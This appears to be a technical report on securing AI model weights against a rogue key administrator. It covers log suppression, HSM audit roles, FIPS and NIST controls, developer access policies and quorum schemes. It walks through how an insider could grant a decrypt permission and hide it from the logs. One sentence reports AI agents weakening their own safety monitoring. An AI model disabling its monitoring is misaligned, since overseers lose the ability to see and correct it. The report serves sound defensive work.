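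An investigator can recover a redirected log if the adversary does not control the new location. An adversary who chose that location may be able to delete the entries sent there. The log at the old location then has a gap, and the entry recording the redirection shows when the gap began.

If an administrator shortens the retention period, the system still writes each log entry and delivers it to the right place, and any alarm that depends on the entry can still go off. The change helps a thief only if nobody looks at the entry before it expires, which a thief can reasonably expect at a company that consults its logs mainly after something has gone wrong.

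Nickolas Sharp pleaded guilty in a data extortion case involving his own employer, which The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* identifies as Ubiquiti, a maker of wireless equipment. He was a senior developer there and had credentials for the company's AWS servers and for its accounts on GitHub, a service that stores source code. His duties included securing the company's cloud systems, according to The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case*.

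In December 2020 Sharp used this access to download gigabytes of confidential data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* states that he altered log retention policies and other files to hide what he was doing. He also changed the names of session files to make his coworkers appear responsible. He then demanded about $1.9 million from the company while posing as an anonymous hacker.

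Sharp seems to have been caught mostly by bad luck. He hid his internet address behind a commercial privacy service, but his home connection failed briefly during the theft and exposed his real address, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*. Some record of the connections must therefore have survived. Investigators also had purchase records for the privacy service, which Sharp could not change.

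His theft involved long downloads, during which something could go wrong. An administrator who needs only a data key has fewer chances to make a mistake, at least if someone else has already copied the file.

Deleting log entries has much the same effect as letting them expire. In a January 2026 indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) alleges that insiders deleted databases and event logs and used an AI tool to find database commands they did not know. If so, an insider's lack of technical skill does little to protect the logs.

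### An auditor inside the HSM

The cloud services above leave it to the customer to separate the people who manage keys from those who manage logs. Some HSMs, such as the Luna Network HSM from the French technology company Thales, enforce this separation themselves. Thales' *HSM Roles* describes a Security Officer, who sets the device's policies, updates its firmware and creates the partition where applications use their keys, and an Auditor, who sets up and archives the logs. No other user, including the Security Officer, can clear the logs.

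Once someone has initialized the Auditor role, the HSM prevents its other administrators from working with the log files and auditors from performing administrative tasks. An adversary who controlled only the Auditor could make the log less complete but could not decrypt anything.

However, the Auditor role is off by default, according to Thales' *Audit Logging*. Without an Auditor, the HSM still records a few critical events, none of which involves using a key: tampering, decommissioning, erasure of its contents, and the creation of the Security Officer and Auditor roles.

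Initializing the Auditor role doesn't change what is recorded. The Auditor has to select more categories. One of them is the use of symmetric keys, the kind that usually protects a data key. The Auditor can record every use or only the first. Recording only the first produces a much smaller log, but it might capture the inference service's decryption and miss a later one by an administrator.

Setting up the Auditor role does not require the Security Officer's presence or cooperation, which keeps the two roles independent. But the appliance that houses the HSM has its own administrator, who can create logins for auditors. If the company has left the Auditor role uninitialized, that administrator could presumably claim it and control the log. Thales advises companies to create the Auditor before the Security Officer so that the log covers the HSM's initialization. Doing so also avoids leaving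 the role open for someone else to claim.

The HSM protects the records it has already written with a chain of codes. Let K be a secret in the HSM, m₁, m₂ and so on the log messages, and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data. The HSM computes a code for each message:

hᵢ = HMAC(K, mᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁), with h₀ = 0

Nobody can feasibly compute an HMAC without knowing the key K. Record i in the log file consists of the message mᵢ and the previous code hᵢ₋₁. The HSM keeps the newest code, hₙ, in its own memory.

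If someone edits the third message, its code no longer matches the copy of h₃ in the fourth record. If they remove the last record, the code for the new final message does not match hₙ. Inserting a false record also causes a mismatch. An auditor can therefore detect tampering with the file, but cannot use the chain to detect a decryption that the HSM was never set to record.

A company has two practical reasons not to record every decryption. The first is that the HSM stops almost all operations if its log storage fills up, so that nobody can use it without a record. The appliance has about 220 GB for audit logs and each record is 448 characters long, so it can hold roughly 490 million records. An HSM that wrote 100 records a second would run out of space in about eight weeks unless the Auditor moved the logs elsewhere. Northmoor's inference service would stop too if it depended on that HSM.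 The second reason is that recording most events may slow the HSM down, as Thales notes.

A factory reset removes the Auditor and the logging settings, but ordinary reinitialization does not. The reset also erases the keys, so it would help a thief only if they could restore the keys from a backup. Companies that rely on the Auditor role therefore need to control their backups.

### Who can change the record of decryptions

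| System | Who can change the record | Does the change leave an entry that this person cannot suppress? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Anyone who can set the IAM policy of the project, folder or organization | Yes, in the Admin Activity log |
| AWS | Anyone with permission to change which events the trail includes | Yes, in the event history for 90 days, and normally in the trail |
| Azure key vaults and Managed HSM | Anyone who can change the diagnostic setting | Probably, in the Activity Log |
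| Thales Luna | The Auditor | Not necessarily |

In the cloud services, several people may be able to change the record, but they cannot easily hide the change. Luna gives this power to one role, the Auditor, with few checks. The Auditor decides whether changes to the log's settings are logged, and can clear the log storage. Luna's arrangement is better for a company that fears one compromised key administrator, provided that someone else is the Auditor and has turned on the right logging categories. If the company fears a compromised Auditor, it should regularly copy the logs to a place the Auditor does not control.

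Programs can hold these powers as well as people. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents doing routine work had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Whether anyone reads the entry in time

An entry that nobody can suppress is useful only if someone reads and understands it. When APT29 changed users' licenses, for example, Microsoft's systems recorded the changes in two logs, and the group could not avoid that by removing a mailbox's license. However, Mandiant found that one of the two kinds of entry shows only who changed a license and whose it was, not what changed. The other kind includes the details, but the log may repeat it several times for a single change, and its contents are sometimes malformed, so software fails to read them.

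A security team would have needed to know that an obscure licensing option controlled email logging. The group also made things harder by mixing harmless administrative actions with harmful ones, according to Computer Weekly.

The person who reads the logs may also be the culprit. After Ubiquiti discovered the theft, it put Sharp on the response team, not knowing that he was the thief, The Record reported. He sent the ransom note while he was on that team. Northmoor has avoided this problem because none of its key administrators belongs to the security team. Smaller companies often have only a few people who understand the cloud account well enough to investigate it, and they tend to be its administrators.

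Sharp's case also shows that solving a theft is different from stopping it. He took the data in December 2020, Ubiquiti told its customers in January, and the FBI searched his home in late March. The evidence was good enough for a guilty plea and a six-year sentence, but by then he had already published some of the files. If he had taken model weights for a foreign government, the theft would count as unseen despite the conviction.

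There are also more ordinary obstacles to using the logs. Google Cloud says that even its broad Editor role does not let the holder read Data Access logs. This restriction is sensible because the logs can contain sensitive information, but the company must remember to give the necessary role to someone who will use it. On a Luna HSM, the Auditor cannot view new entries until the HSM has moved them to the appliance, a step called rotation. Thales adds that the entries identify the session and application behind a request. If several employees can run that application, the company needs another record to identify who made the request.

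Watching for changes to the logging is better than looking for a bad decryption among millions of good ones. Changes to log settings are rare, so an alarm on each one would create little work. A company can also check for missing entries by comparing the inference service's own count of its decrypt requests with the number in the log. If the service's count is much higher, something has removed entries, whatever the settings appear to be. This comparison would not reveal an exemption for A, because the missing entry would be A's and not the inference service's.

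Suppose Northmoor has an alarm of this kind, and A excludes the key service's events from the log. The security team receives the alarm five minutes later and takes another ten minutes to ask A's colleagues about the change and remove A's access, which is a very quick response. That is soon enough if A is still copying the weights file. But if the adversary already has the file, A can send the decrypt request before losing access, because Northmoor's rules don't require A to wait.

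## What FIPS 140-3 and weight-security standards require of administrators

FIPS 140-3, the standard buyers ask about most, mainly covers devices. Northmoor could buy a certified HSM, follow the standard fully and still let A change a key policy alone. Other documents give more guidance on dividing work among staff, and a few specifically address model weights. An AI developer should check whether each document covers the people who can edit key policies and log settings, or only those who can open the weights.

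### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), which takes its technical requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. A cryptographic module can be an HSM or encryption software. Federal agencies must follow FIPS 140-3 when they use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information, and private companies may adopt it.

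A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, turns each requirement into a statement that a laboratory can test. It lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take. NIST may adjust parts of both standards. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) contains NIST's changes to the tests. NIST interprets difficult points in a separate guidance document, which it has updated four times in 2026.

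ISO sells its standards and doesn't allow buyers to share their copies with colleagues. NIST has a limited number of copies to give to people who ask, according to its *FIPS 140-3 Standards*. Many people who rely on a FIPS certificate have therefore probably never read the requirements behind it.

To get a certificate, a vendor hires an accredited independent laboratory to test the module. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate, according to their *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). The manual explains that vendors seek validation because the program treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted, so federal agencies cannot use unvalidated products where they need encryption.

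The requirements fall into 11 areas, one of which is roles, services and authentication. The module receives a level from 1 to 4 in each area. Its overall level is the lowest of these, as NIST (2009) set out in a draft of FIPS 140-3 that it later abandoned in favor of the ISO text. An HSM rated Level 3 overall should therefore meet at least the Level 3 rules on authentication.

A FIPS 140-3 certificate applies to what is inside the module's "cryptographic boundary", a perimeter the vendor must define. A customer's cloud account is outside it, so no laboratory has examined Northmoor's key policy or log settings, or would have reason to. NIST warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure" and leaves the module's operator to decide whether the protection is good enough for the data's owner.

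### Crypto officers, users and maintainers

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2012), the edition that FIPS 140-3 names, defines a crypto officer as a person, or a process acting for one, that initializes or manages a module, so a program can be a crypto officer. A user obtains cryptographic services such as decryption. Someone in the maintenance role services the hardware or runs diagnostics. The module must erase its unprotected keys whenever anyone enters or leaves that role, so that a repair technician can't steal them.

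The crypto officer is the only role that FIPS 140-3 requires every module to have. The previous standard, FIPS 140-2, also required a user role, according to *VE 03*, Mozilla's worksheet for the older requirements. Neither standard specifies exactly which powers the crypto officer should have, and vendors differ widely. Azure Managed HSM's crypto officer can export keys, AWS CloudHSM's does not handle keys, and Thales Luna HSM's creates keys and can also decrypt with them. An inspector who asks Northmoor for a list of its crypto officers would learn little without knowing which product it uses.

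The levels differ in how the module checks who is giving it instructions. The adopted standard has the same sequence as NIST's 2009 draft:

| Level | Authentication the module must perform | What the module can know about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Which role someone has selected |
| 2 | Role-based | That someone has the credential for that role |
| 3 | Identity-based | Which registered person or program it is, and that they may take the role |
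| 4 | Identity-based, with more than one factor | The same, with stronger proof |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for an investigation. At Level 2, five administrators could share one crypto officer password, and the HSM could not tell them apart. Its log could show that a crypto officer had created a new user, but not which administrator it was. At Level 3, each administrator must prove their own identity before acting.

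Better authentication mostly keeps outsiders from posing as administrators. In the FIPS 140-2 tests that Mozilla reproduces, the chance of a random guess succeeding must be below one in a million, and the chance of any guess succeeding within a minute must be below one in 100,000. A random seven-digit PIN passes the first test, since a single guess has a one in ten million chance, and it passes the second if the module allows no more than 99 guesses a minute. These limits don't stop a state service that has recruited A, because A knows the PIN. Multi-factor authentication helps against a stolen password but not against an administrator who has been bribed.

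### One person in every role

FIPS 140-3 allows one person to hold several roles. The 2009 draft said so directly, and the ISO standard kept the rule.

If several operators can use a module at the same time, the module must "internally maintain the separation of the roles assumed by each operator". This requirement applies to sessions and does not impose separation of duties. Suppose A logs in as crypto officer while the inference service is logged in as a user. The module must prevent A's session from using the inference service's permission to decrypt, but it need not prevent A from logging in again as a user.

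The rule on changing roles is similar. If a Level 3 module lets an operator switch roles, it must check that the operator is authorized to take the new role. The customer decides who is authorized.

Suppose Northmoor moved its master key to its own HSM, validated at Level 3, and registered A as both crypto officer and user. A logs in with a personal card and PIN, and the HSM verifies A's identity. After some routine administration, A switches to the user role. The HSM checks that A is authorized for that role and decrypts the data key on request. All of this complies with the HSM's validation. A Level 4 HSM might also have required a fingerprint, but A could have provided one.

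Northmoor would do better to register A as crypto officer only. A Level 3 module makes this possible because it can identify A individually, which Level 1 and Level 2 modules aren't required to do. But the restriction fails if the crypto officer can create a second user or reset an existing user's password. FIPS 140-3 allows vendors to give the crypto officer those powers, so whoever configures the HSM is responsible for separating the roles.

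### Auditors and second approvers

FIPS 140-3 does not require an independent auditor. The 2009 draft listed audit functions among the crypto officer's jobs, and ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the new edition of ISO/IEC 19790, does the same. Its definition gives initialization, sensitive security parameters (which include keys) and auditing as examples of what a crypto officer manages. A product that gives one person both the keys and the log therefore fits the newer definition even more plainly than the older one, which gave no examples. Vendors can add other roles, as Thales did with the Luna Auditor, but a competitor without such a role can earn the same certificate.

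It is not entirely clear when the 2025 edition of the ISO standards will govern FIPS certificates. Under FIPS 140-3, the latest edition applies, but NIST's program page still listed the 2012 edition when the agency last updated it in November 2025. The answer does not change how FIPS 140-3 treats a lone administrator.

FIPS 140-3 also does not require dual control, a rule that two people must act together to perform an operation. Two of its provisions are slightly similar.

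The first concerns keys that people carry by hand. At Levels 3 and 4, the 2009 draft required these keys to enter or leave the module either encrypted or under split knowledge, which divides a secret so that no one person knows all of it. A vendor can satisfy this with encryption alone, and even split knowledge protects the master key only while it is outside the HSM. The rule does not apply when an administrator asks the HSM to decrypt a data key, which is all that A needs.

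The second concerns modules that can pass data through unencrypted. Such a module must perform "two independent internal actions" before it switches encryption off, so that a single error cannot expose the data. Both actions happen inside the module, and one operator can trigger them.

NIST's guidance has an entry on multi-operator authentication, in which a module performs a service only after several people log in. The entry explains how the standard applies to vendors who offer this feature, but does not require anyone to offer it. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, which lists changes to the guidance up to November 20, 2026, includes no new requirement for an auditor or a second approver. Most of the recent changes concern random numbers, self-tests and new algorithms. The entry on authorized roles last changed in March 2024.

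One addition from September 2025 affects administrators because it covers who replaces a module's default login data, such as a factory password. A new HSM has to allow a first login before any user has personal credentials, and whoever sets the first crypto officer password controls the device until others have credentials. A company that wants two people to share control should have both present when that password is set.

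### Finding these powers in a security policy

Each validated module has a public security policy that states the rules under which it operates. This is the best place for a buyer to check what a product's roles can do, though these policies can be long. Crypto4A's *QASM Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy*, for example, is 222 pages.

The vendor must document every service the module offers, including its inputs, its outputs and the roles that may perform it. For a module like Crypto4A's, Northmoor would use this documentation to find which role can decrypt, which can create operators or replace their credentials, and which can clear the log or change what it records. If the same role can do all of these, a single person in that role can do everything. If the powers are split between roles, Northmoor must still check that different people hold those roles and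 that no role can appoint another.

The policy describes what the module allows in its validated configuration. It does not identify who holds the cards at Northmoor. For a cloud key service, it also does not cover the customer's key policies, so a reader could study all of it and miss the route A would take.

### FIPS 140-2 certificates after September 2026

Many HSMs in use today have FIPS 140-2 certificates. Those certificates moved to "Historical" status after September 21, 2026, according to Yubico, which makes hardware login keys. NIST says the Historical list is for reference only and agencies should not use it to decide what to buy. An agency that already owns such a module can weigh the risk of keeping it.

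Historical status does not mean that anyone has found a flaw. The program has a separate category for revoked certificates. A private AI developer may keep using an older HSM, although any government customers could want a current certificate.

Replacing the HSM would not by itself change what a key administrator can do. FIPS 140-2 required a module to have both a crypto officer role and a user role, but did not require different people to fill them. If Northmoor swapped a FIPS 140-2 device for a FIPS 140-3 one and copied its settings, A would have the same powers on the new device.

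### Controls on the organization

NIST has another standard that does address people like A. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a catalog of measures for a whole organization. Federal agencies choose from it according to how much harm a breach would do, starting from a low, moderate or high baseline, which is a ready-made selection of controls. Private companies can use the catalog voluntarily. Five of its controls bear on key administrators:

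| Control | What it requires | Baselines that include it | What it could do at Northmoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties that need different people, and set access to match | Moderate and high | Separate key policies from log settings |
| AU-9(4), access to logging functions | Let only a chosen subset of privileged users manage logging | Moderate and high | Take the log settings away from A |
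| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Require two people to approve chosen commands or actions | None | Stop A from changing a key policy or log setting alone |
| CM-5(4), dual authorization for changes | Require two people to approve and make changes to chosen parts of a system | None | The same |
| AU-9(5), dual authorization for audit records | Require two people to approve moving or deleting chosen records | None | Protect log entries that already exist |

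In its explanation of AC-5, NIST says that people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. At Northmoor, A, B, C, D and E all do both, so an assessor working from the moderate baseline would have good grounds to object.

If Northmoor separated these duties, A could still add a decrypt permission and use it, but the log would keep both entries, which would mainly make A easier to catch.

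Dual authorization for key policies would stop A at the first step, and NIST provides AC-3(2) and CM-5(4) for this purpose. Neither is in any baseline, so an agency can meet the high baseline without them. AU-9(5) is narrower than its title suggests because it covers only moving or deleting audit records. A could instead exclude the key service's events from the audit trail, so that no record of them is created.

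All five controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in. Northmoor would have to specify which duties need separating and which commands need two people. If it listed "deleting a master key" but left out "changing a key policy", an assessor might well find that it had implemented AC-3(2) correctly. The blanks are reasonable in a catalog that has to suit every government agency. But because a company can honestly report using dual authorization while A's route stays open, a customer or regulator should ask to see the list of commands.

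NIST's profile for federal key management systems, SP 800-152 (Barker, Branstad and Smid, 2015), covers the whole system, including the people who run it. It names an audit administrator as a role distinct from the system administrator and the cryptographic officer. FIPS 140-3 has no such role. A cloud customer who adopted the profile would have to map its roles onto the provider's permissions. At AWS, for instance, the audit administrator would have to control the trail, and the cryptographic officer could not be allowed to change it.

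### A European profile for HSMs

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products. Its users write protection profiles, which list what a type of product must do. EN 419221-5 is the European profile for HSMs used by trust service providers, which are companies that issue digital certificates and create electronic signatures under EU law. A person whose signing key is stored in a provider's HSM needs some assurance that the provider's staff can't sign in their name, so EN 419221-5 has to address administrators.

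The profile distinguishes the administrator from the key user and introduces "assigned" keys. Anyone using an assigned key must present its authorization data, such as a password. An administrator cannot simply replace that data, because the HSM accepts a change only from someone who presents the current data.

This prevents the takeover by password reset that CloudHSM allows unless the customer configures a quorum. If Northmoor kept its master key as an assigned key and gave the authorization data only to the inference service, an HSM administrator could not take over the key by a reset. But nobody could help if Northmoor lost the authorization data.

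The inference service must still store that data somewhere. An administrator of the computers the service runs on might be able to read the data there, and the HSM would receive a valid request from a legitimate user. The profile covers the HSM but not the settings of those computers or the place where Northmoor sends its logs. It also applies only to customers who manage their own HSM keys.

### RAND's security levels

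RAND's 2024 report on securing weights defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. The first level covers amateurs, the second professionals looking for an easy target, the third criminal syndicates and insiders, the fourth the ordinary operations of leading state services, and the fifth those services' highest priorities. The adversary who controls A belongs at the fourth or fifth level. RAND judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that reaching it would take years of research and help from governments.

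Some of the report's main recommendations apply to keys indirectly. It advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Northmoor could claim to follow the second recommendation fully because no employee has permission to decrypt, but five employees can grant themselves that permission.

RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which a processor keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of its hardware. That hardware can prove which software it is running, and a key service can be set to release the data key only to approved software running there. A's own laptop would not meet this condition, even if A had permission to decrypt. At AWS, however, the customer can set the condition in the key policy, and an administrator who is allowed to replace the policy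 can remove it. Confidential computing therefore restrains A only if something else protects the policy.

RAND also recommends a program to detect insider threats, which applies to key administrators as much as to anyone. It could identify A only if the company monitors people who currently have no access to the weights.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter concerns the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

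A signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders. An appendix lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, which include encrypting stored weights with at least 256-bit security, keeping the keys in secure hardware, and allowing access only to software and people that the signatory has explicitly authorized. The signatory must review the list of authorized software and people at least every six months. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

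These measures are more specific about encryption than most public commitments, but they mainly govern access to the weights and the storage of the keys. A review every six months would find a former employee who had kept permission to decrypt, but probably not A, who needs the permission for less than a minute and could remove it afterward.

The requirement about insiders goes further, at least in principle. A company that takes it seriously would have to consider an employee who can authorize others, which would give it a reason to restrict who can edit key policies and log settings. The code leaves that decision to the signatory. A regulator could reasonably ask how the company's security goal applies to its key administrators.

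### What developers say they do

In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic made the unusually broad proposal that developers apply two-party control to every system they use to develop, train, host and deploy their most capable models. Nobody would have standing access to critical production systems. Employees would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. If a company counted its key service and log settings among those systems, an administrator would need a coworker's agreement before working on either.

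However, B can approve A's access without approving what A does with it. B might let A in for an hour to rotate a key, and A could use that hour to edit the key policy. B would not necessarily see the edit. A stricter version would have B approve the exact change.

When Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for a new model in May 2025, it said they included two-party authorization for access to model weights, tighter control of changes, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The tighter control of changes could cover key policies and log settings, but the public description is too short to tell. The limits on outgoing data would slow the copying of the weights file but not the release of a data key.

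OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service that employees use to request access. Access to storage that contains model weights needs approval from more than one person, and grants for sensitive resources expire after a set time. These rules restrict people who request access in the normal way, and one dishonest approver cannot approve access to that storage alone.

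Somebody also administers AccessManager and the cloud accounts beneath it. If that person can add a permission directly in the cloud account, they can bypass the approvers. The protection then depends on whether the account blocks changes made outside the service, and on who can alter that block. OpenAI's description covers the storage that holds weights. To stop someone in A's position, the same protection would also need to cover the key service and the log settings.

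Both companies have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker. They could still say whether one employee acting alone can change a key policy or a log setting, since answering "no" would reveal little.

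## Dual control, split knowledge and quorum authentication

A company can stop an administrator from acting alone by requiring someone else to take part. It can use dual control by two people, split knowledge of a secret, or quorum authentication, often written "M of N", in which at least M of N registered people must approve an operation. These controls protect against different things, though vendors sometimes use the terms loosely.

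Dual control does not require a divided secret. Northmoor could set up its systems to require both A and B to approve every change to a key policy, each using their own complete login.

Split knowledge gives less lasting control. Suppose Northmoor gives A the first half of a backup password and B the second half, so that neither can open the backup alone. Once both have typed their halves into a computer, anyone who controls that computer can copy the whole password and open the backup again without them. Combining the halves somewhere that nobody can copy from, such as inside an HSM, prevents this.

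A quorum extends dual control to larger groups and allows for absences. With a quorum of 3 of 5, an adversary needs three credentials, and the company can lose two without losing control. If the quorum is M of N members, the company locks itself out when it loses more than N − M credentials. Raising M without adding members therefore makes theft harder but lockout more likely.

Quorum authentication checks the number of credentials used, but not whether different people hold them. The walkthrough in Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* creates all three members' keys on one computer, for demonstration purposes. If a company left them there, one person could satisfy the quorum. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* therefore advises that nobody should keep enough private keys to reach the quorum.

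### Shamir's secret sharing

Cutting a password in half is a poor way to split it. A 16-digit password has 10¹⁶ possible values, but someone who knows the first eight digits has only 10⁸ left to try. Losing either half also means losing the password. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme in 1979 that solves both problems, and according to Microsoft, Azure Managed HSM uses it to protect its recovery material.

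The scheme works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. To split a secret 2 of 3, a dealer chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each of three people a different point elsewhere on it. Any two of them can work out the line and find where it crosses the axis.

The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number, written "mod". Let the prime be 17, the secret S be 11 and the slope a be 5, which the scheme picks at random. The line is

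f(x) = S + ax = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

and the three shares are:

| Person | x | 11 + 5x | Share (mod 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 21 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 26 | 9 |

A's share equals S + a and B's equals S + 2a. Doubling A's share and subtracting B's leaves S:

2 × 16 − 4 = 28 = 11 (mod 17)

Without another share, A knows only that S + a = 16 (mod 17). If the slope a were 0, the secret S would be 16, and if a were 6, S would be 10. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so A's share gives no information about S, however much computing power A has.

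For a larger quorum, the scheme replaces the line with a curve that has M − 1 random coefficients:

f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹ (mod p), where m = M

Any M points determine the curve, but with only M − 1 points every value of the secret remains possible. The prime p must be larger than the secret, so splitting a 256-bit key as a single number requires a prime of at least 78 digits.

Shamir's scheme protects the secret only between its splitting and its reconstruction. Whoever created the line knew that the secret was 11, and the computer on which A and B combined their shares now has it too.

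### Checked approvals and threshold cryptography

In many products, the HSM holds the whole key and enforces a quorum by checking approvals. It verifies the signatures or cards that people present and performs the operation if there are at least M. The mathematics does not prevent the HSM from using the key with fewer approvals, so the protection depends on who can change the HSM's software, the value of M or the list of approvers.

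Threshold cryptography makes it impossible to use the key without M shares. Each of N devices permanently keeps one share. To decrypt data, M of the devices each compute a partial result from their share, and a program combines the results without any device reassembling the key.

The shares in the example above can show how this works. In some public-key encryption schemes, decrypting a message means raising a number c, taken from the message, to the power of the secret key. Let the secret key be 11, and use a number system in which c¹⁷ = 1. A's device computes c¹⁶ and B's device computes c⁴. The combining program squares the first result and divides it by the second:

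(c¹⁶)² ÷ c⁴ = c²⁸ = c¹⁷ × c¹¹ = c¹¹

The program now has c¹¹, which is enough to decrypt this message. With numbers of realistic size, the program could not feasibly work out the key from c¹¹, so it would need both devices again for the next message. An administrator who changed M from two to one in a settings file would gain nothing, because one share cannot produce the result.

Threshold cryptography would protect Northmoor's master key, but the decrypted data key would still arrive in one piece at the inference service. If the devices answered requests automatically, an adversary who could send a valid request, or who controlled two of the devices, would not need any person's approval. Each of the five HSM products described below has the whole key when it decrypts.

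### Signed approvals at Google and AWS

Google introduced Single-tenant Cloud HSM in February 2026. It gives a customer a dedicated cluster of HSM partitions, called an instance. Google maintains the instance, and the customer's administrators control it through a quorum. These administrators authorize Google to perform cryptographic operations in the instance and can withdraw that authorization at any time (Bapat and Rad, 2026, *Introducing Single-tenant Cloud HSM to support more data encryption control*).

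The customer needs at least three quorum members and must require at least two approvals. The number of required approvals must be lower than the number of members, so that losing one key does not lock everyone out. Each member has a private key for signing and a public key that Google's service uses to check the signatures. The customer creates these keys outside Google Cloud, preferably on physical tokens. Every member must sign to register the first set of keys. After that, the customer can add and remove members but can never change the number of required approvals.

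Later operations have three stages:

1. **Proposal.** Someone with the Proposer role proposes a specific operation, such as adding a member. The service takes a fixed snapshot of the system's state and issues challenges, which are pieces of data for the members to sign.
2. **Approval.** The required number of members sign challenges with their private keys. Someone with the Quorum Member role uploads the signatures, and the service checks them.
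3. **Execution.** Someone with the Executor role runs the operation. This has to happen within 24 hours of the proposal, or the proposal expires.

Only one proposal can be active at a time. Adding a member requires signatures from the existing quorum and from the new member, who signs with the new key. Google Cloud recommends dividing the three roles among at least two people so that nobody has all of them.

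The quorum must approve adding and removing members, replacing their signing keys, and refreshing, disabling, enabling or deleting the instance. Creating an encryption key does not need quorum approval, but it does require the Cloud KMS Admin role and a special key creator role. Using a key in the instance does not need quorum approval either, as Google Cloud says this requires no special permissions. Bapat and Rad describe the quorum as "preventing any single individual from making unauthorized changes", which is accurate for the instance. However, Google does not list changing the access policy of a key inside the instance as an operation that needs a quorum.

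This arrangement also gives the customer some reason to look after its signing keys. A quorum must refresh an instance at least every 730 days, or Google's service disables it. A customer who loses too many signing keys to form a quorum will therefore eventually lose the use of every encryption key in the instance, and Google cannot help. Google recommends registering at least one spare key.

AWS CloudHSM also uses signatures, but each approval is less specific. An officer who wants to create a user logs in and requests a token from the HSM. Officers sign the token outside the HSM with their own private keys. The first officer then submits the signatures to the HSM, which checks them and allows that officer to perform one operation before the token becomes invalid.

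In AWS's example for its older management tool, the officer who requests the token also signs it, and that signature counts toward the quorum. With a quorum of two, the officer therefore needs only one colleague's signature.

Each token in that tool covers a category of operations. A token approved for user management lets the officer create a user, delete one or change someone's password. At a company using the tool, B could sign a token believing that A was creating a test account, and A could instead use it to reset the inference service's password. A Google proposal reduces this risk because it specifies the operation, including any new member's public key, before anyone signs.

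CloudHSM also protects the quorum setting. AWS says the HSM accepts a new value only if the number of approvers is at least the current value. AWS also requires the quorum for managing users to be no higher than the quorum for changing quorum values. Otherwise, if a customer required three approvals to create a user but only two to change a quorum value, two officers could lower the user-creation requirement to two and then create the user.

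Customers can set optional quorums on individual keys too. AWS lists the operations that these can cover:

- wrapping and unwrapping, which export and import keys in encrypted form
- sharing a key with another user, or ending the sharing
- changing a key's attributes, which determine what it can do
- signing with a key

The list does not include decrypting data, so a quorum on the master key could stop its owner from acting alone to share it with a new user, but would not stop an existing user from decrypting the data key.

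The quorum value for a key also cannot exceed the number of users who own or share it, according to AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI*. If Northmoor wanted three people to approve changes to its master key, at least three users would need access to the key, and each could presumably decrypt with it alone. This is a poor tradeoff for an AI developer, because controlling changes to the key would mean letting more people decrypt the weights.

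### Split credentials in Luna, nShield and Azure

Thales' Luna HSMs can divide each role's login secret among as many as 16 physical USB keys. The holders plug their keys one at a time into a handheld device connected directly to the HSM, which combines the pieces internally, so the whole secret never appears on an administrator's computer. In an example from Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication*, a company splits the Security Officer's secret among five people and requires any three to log in, and nobody can present the same key twice.

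A Luna customer can choose different values of M and N for each role, or not split any role's secret. If the customer splits the Auditor's secret, several people are needed to change what the HSM records. Backing up or restoring keys requires both the Crypto Officer's secret and the secret of the "domain", the group of HSMs that may copy keys from one another. The customer can split each of these too.

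A quorum on a Luna HSM authorizes access to a role but not each action taken in that role. If three people log in as Security Officer to update the firmware, whoever is at the console can presumably also change a security policy during that session, so the other two need to stay, watch and understand what that person is doing.

Thales sets the authentication type of its network HSMs at the factory, so buyers should check which type they have. Thales' *Authentication* says that HSMs with password authentication have no dual control. Customers can reuse one secret for several HSMs or roles for convenience, but a group that can access one can then access them all.

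Entrust, a US security company, uses the term Security World for a group of its nShield HSMs and the smart cards and encrypted key files that belong with them. A set of administrator cards controls recovery and replacement operations, such as adding another HSM to the Security World or moving keys to a new set of cards. The keys that authorize these operations are split among the cards. A customer chooses the total number of cards, from 1 to 64, and can set a different quorum for each operation.

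Entrust allows a quorum of one card, except in a special mode for the European HSM profile EN 419221-5, where the minimum is two. In many cases, it recommends requiring more than half the cards. If only 2 of 5 cards are required, two separate pairs of people could each act without the other pair knowing. Requiring 3 of 5 means that any two groups large enough to act must share a card, so a company with three cards in its safe can be certain that nobody else has enough to act.

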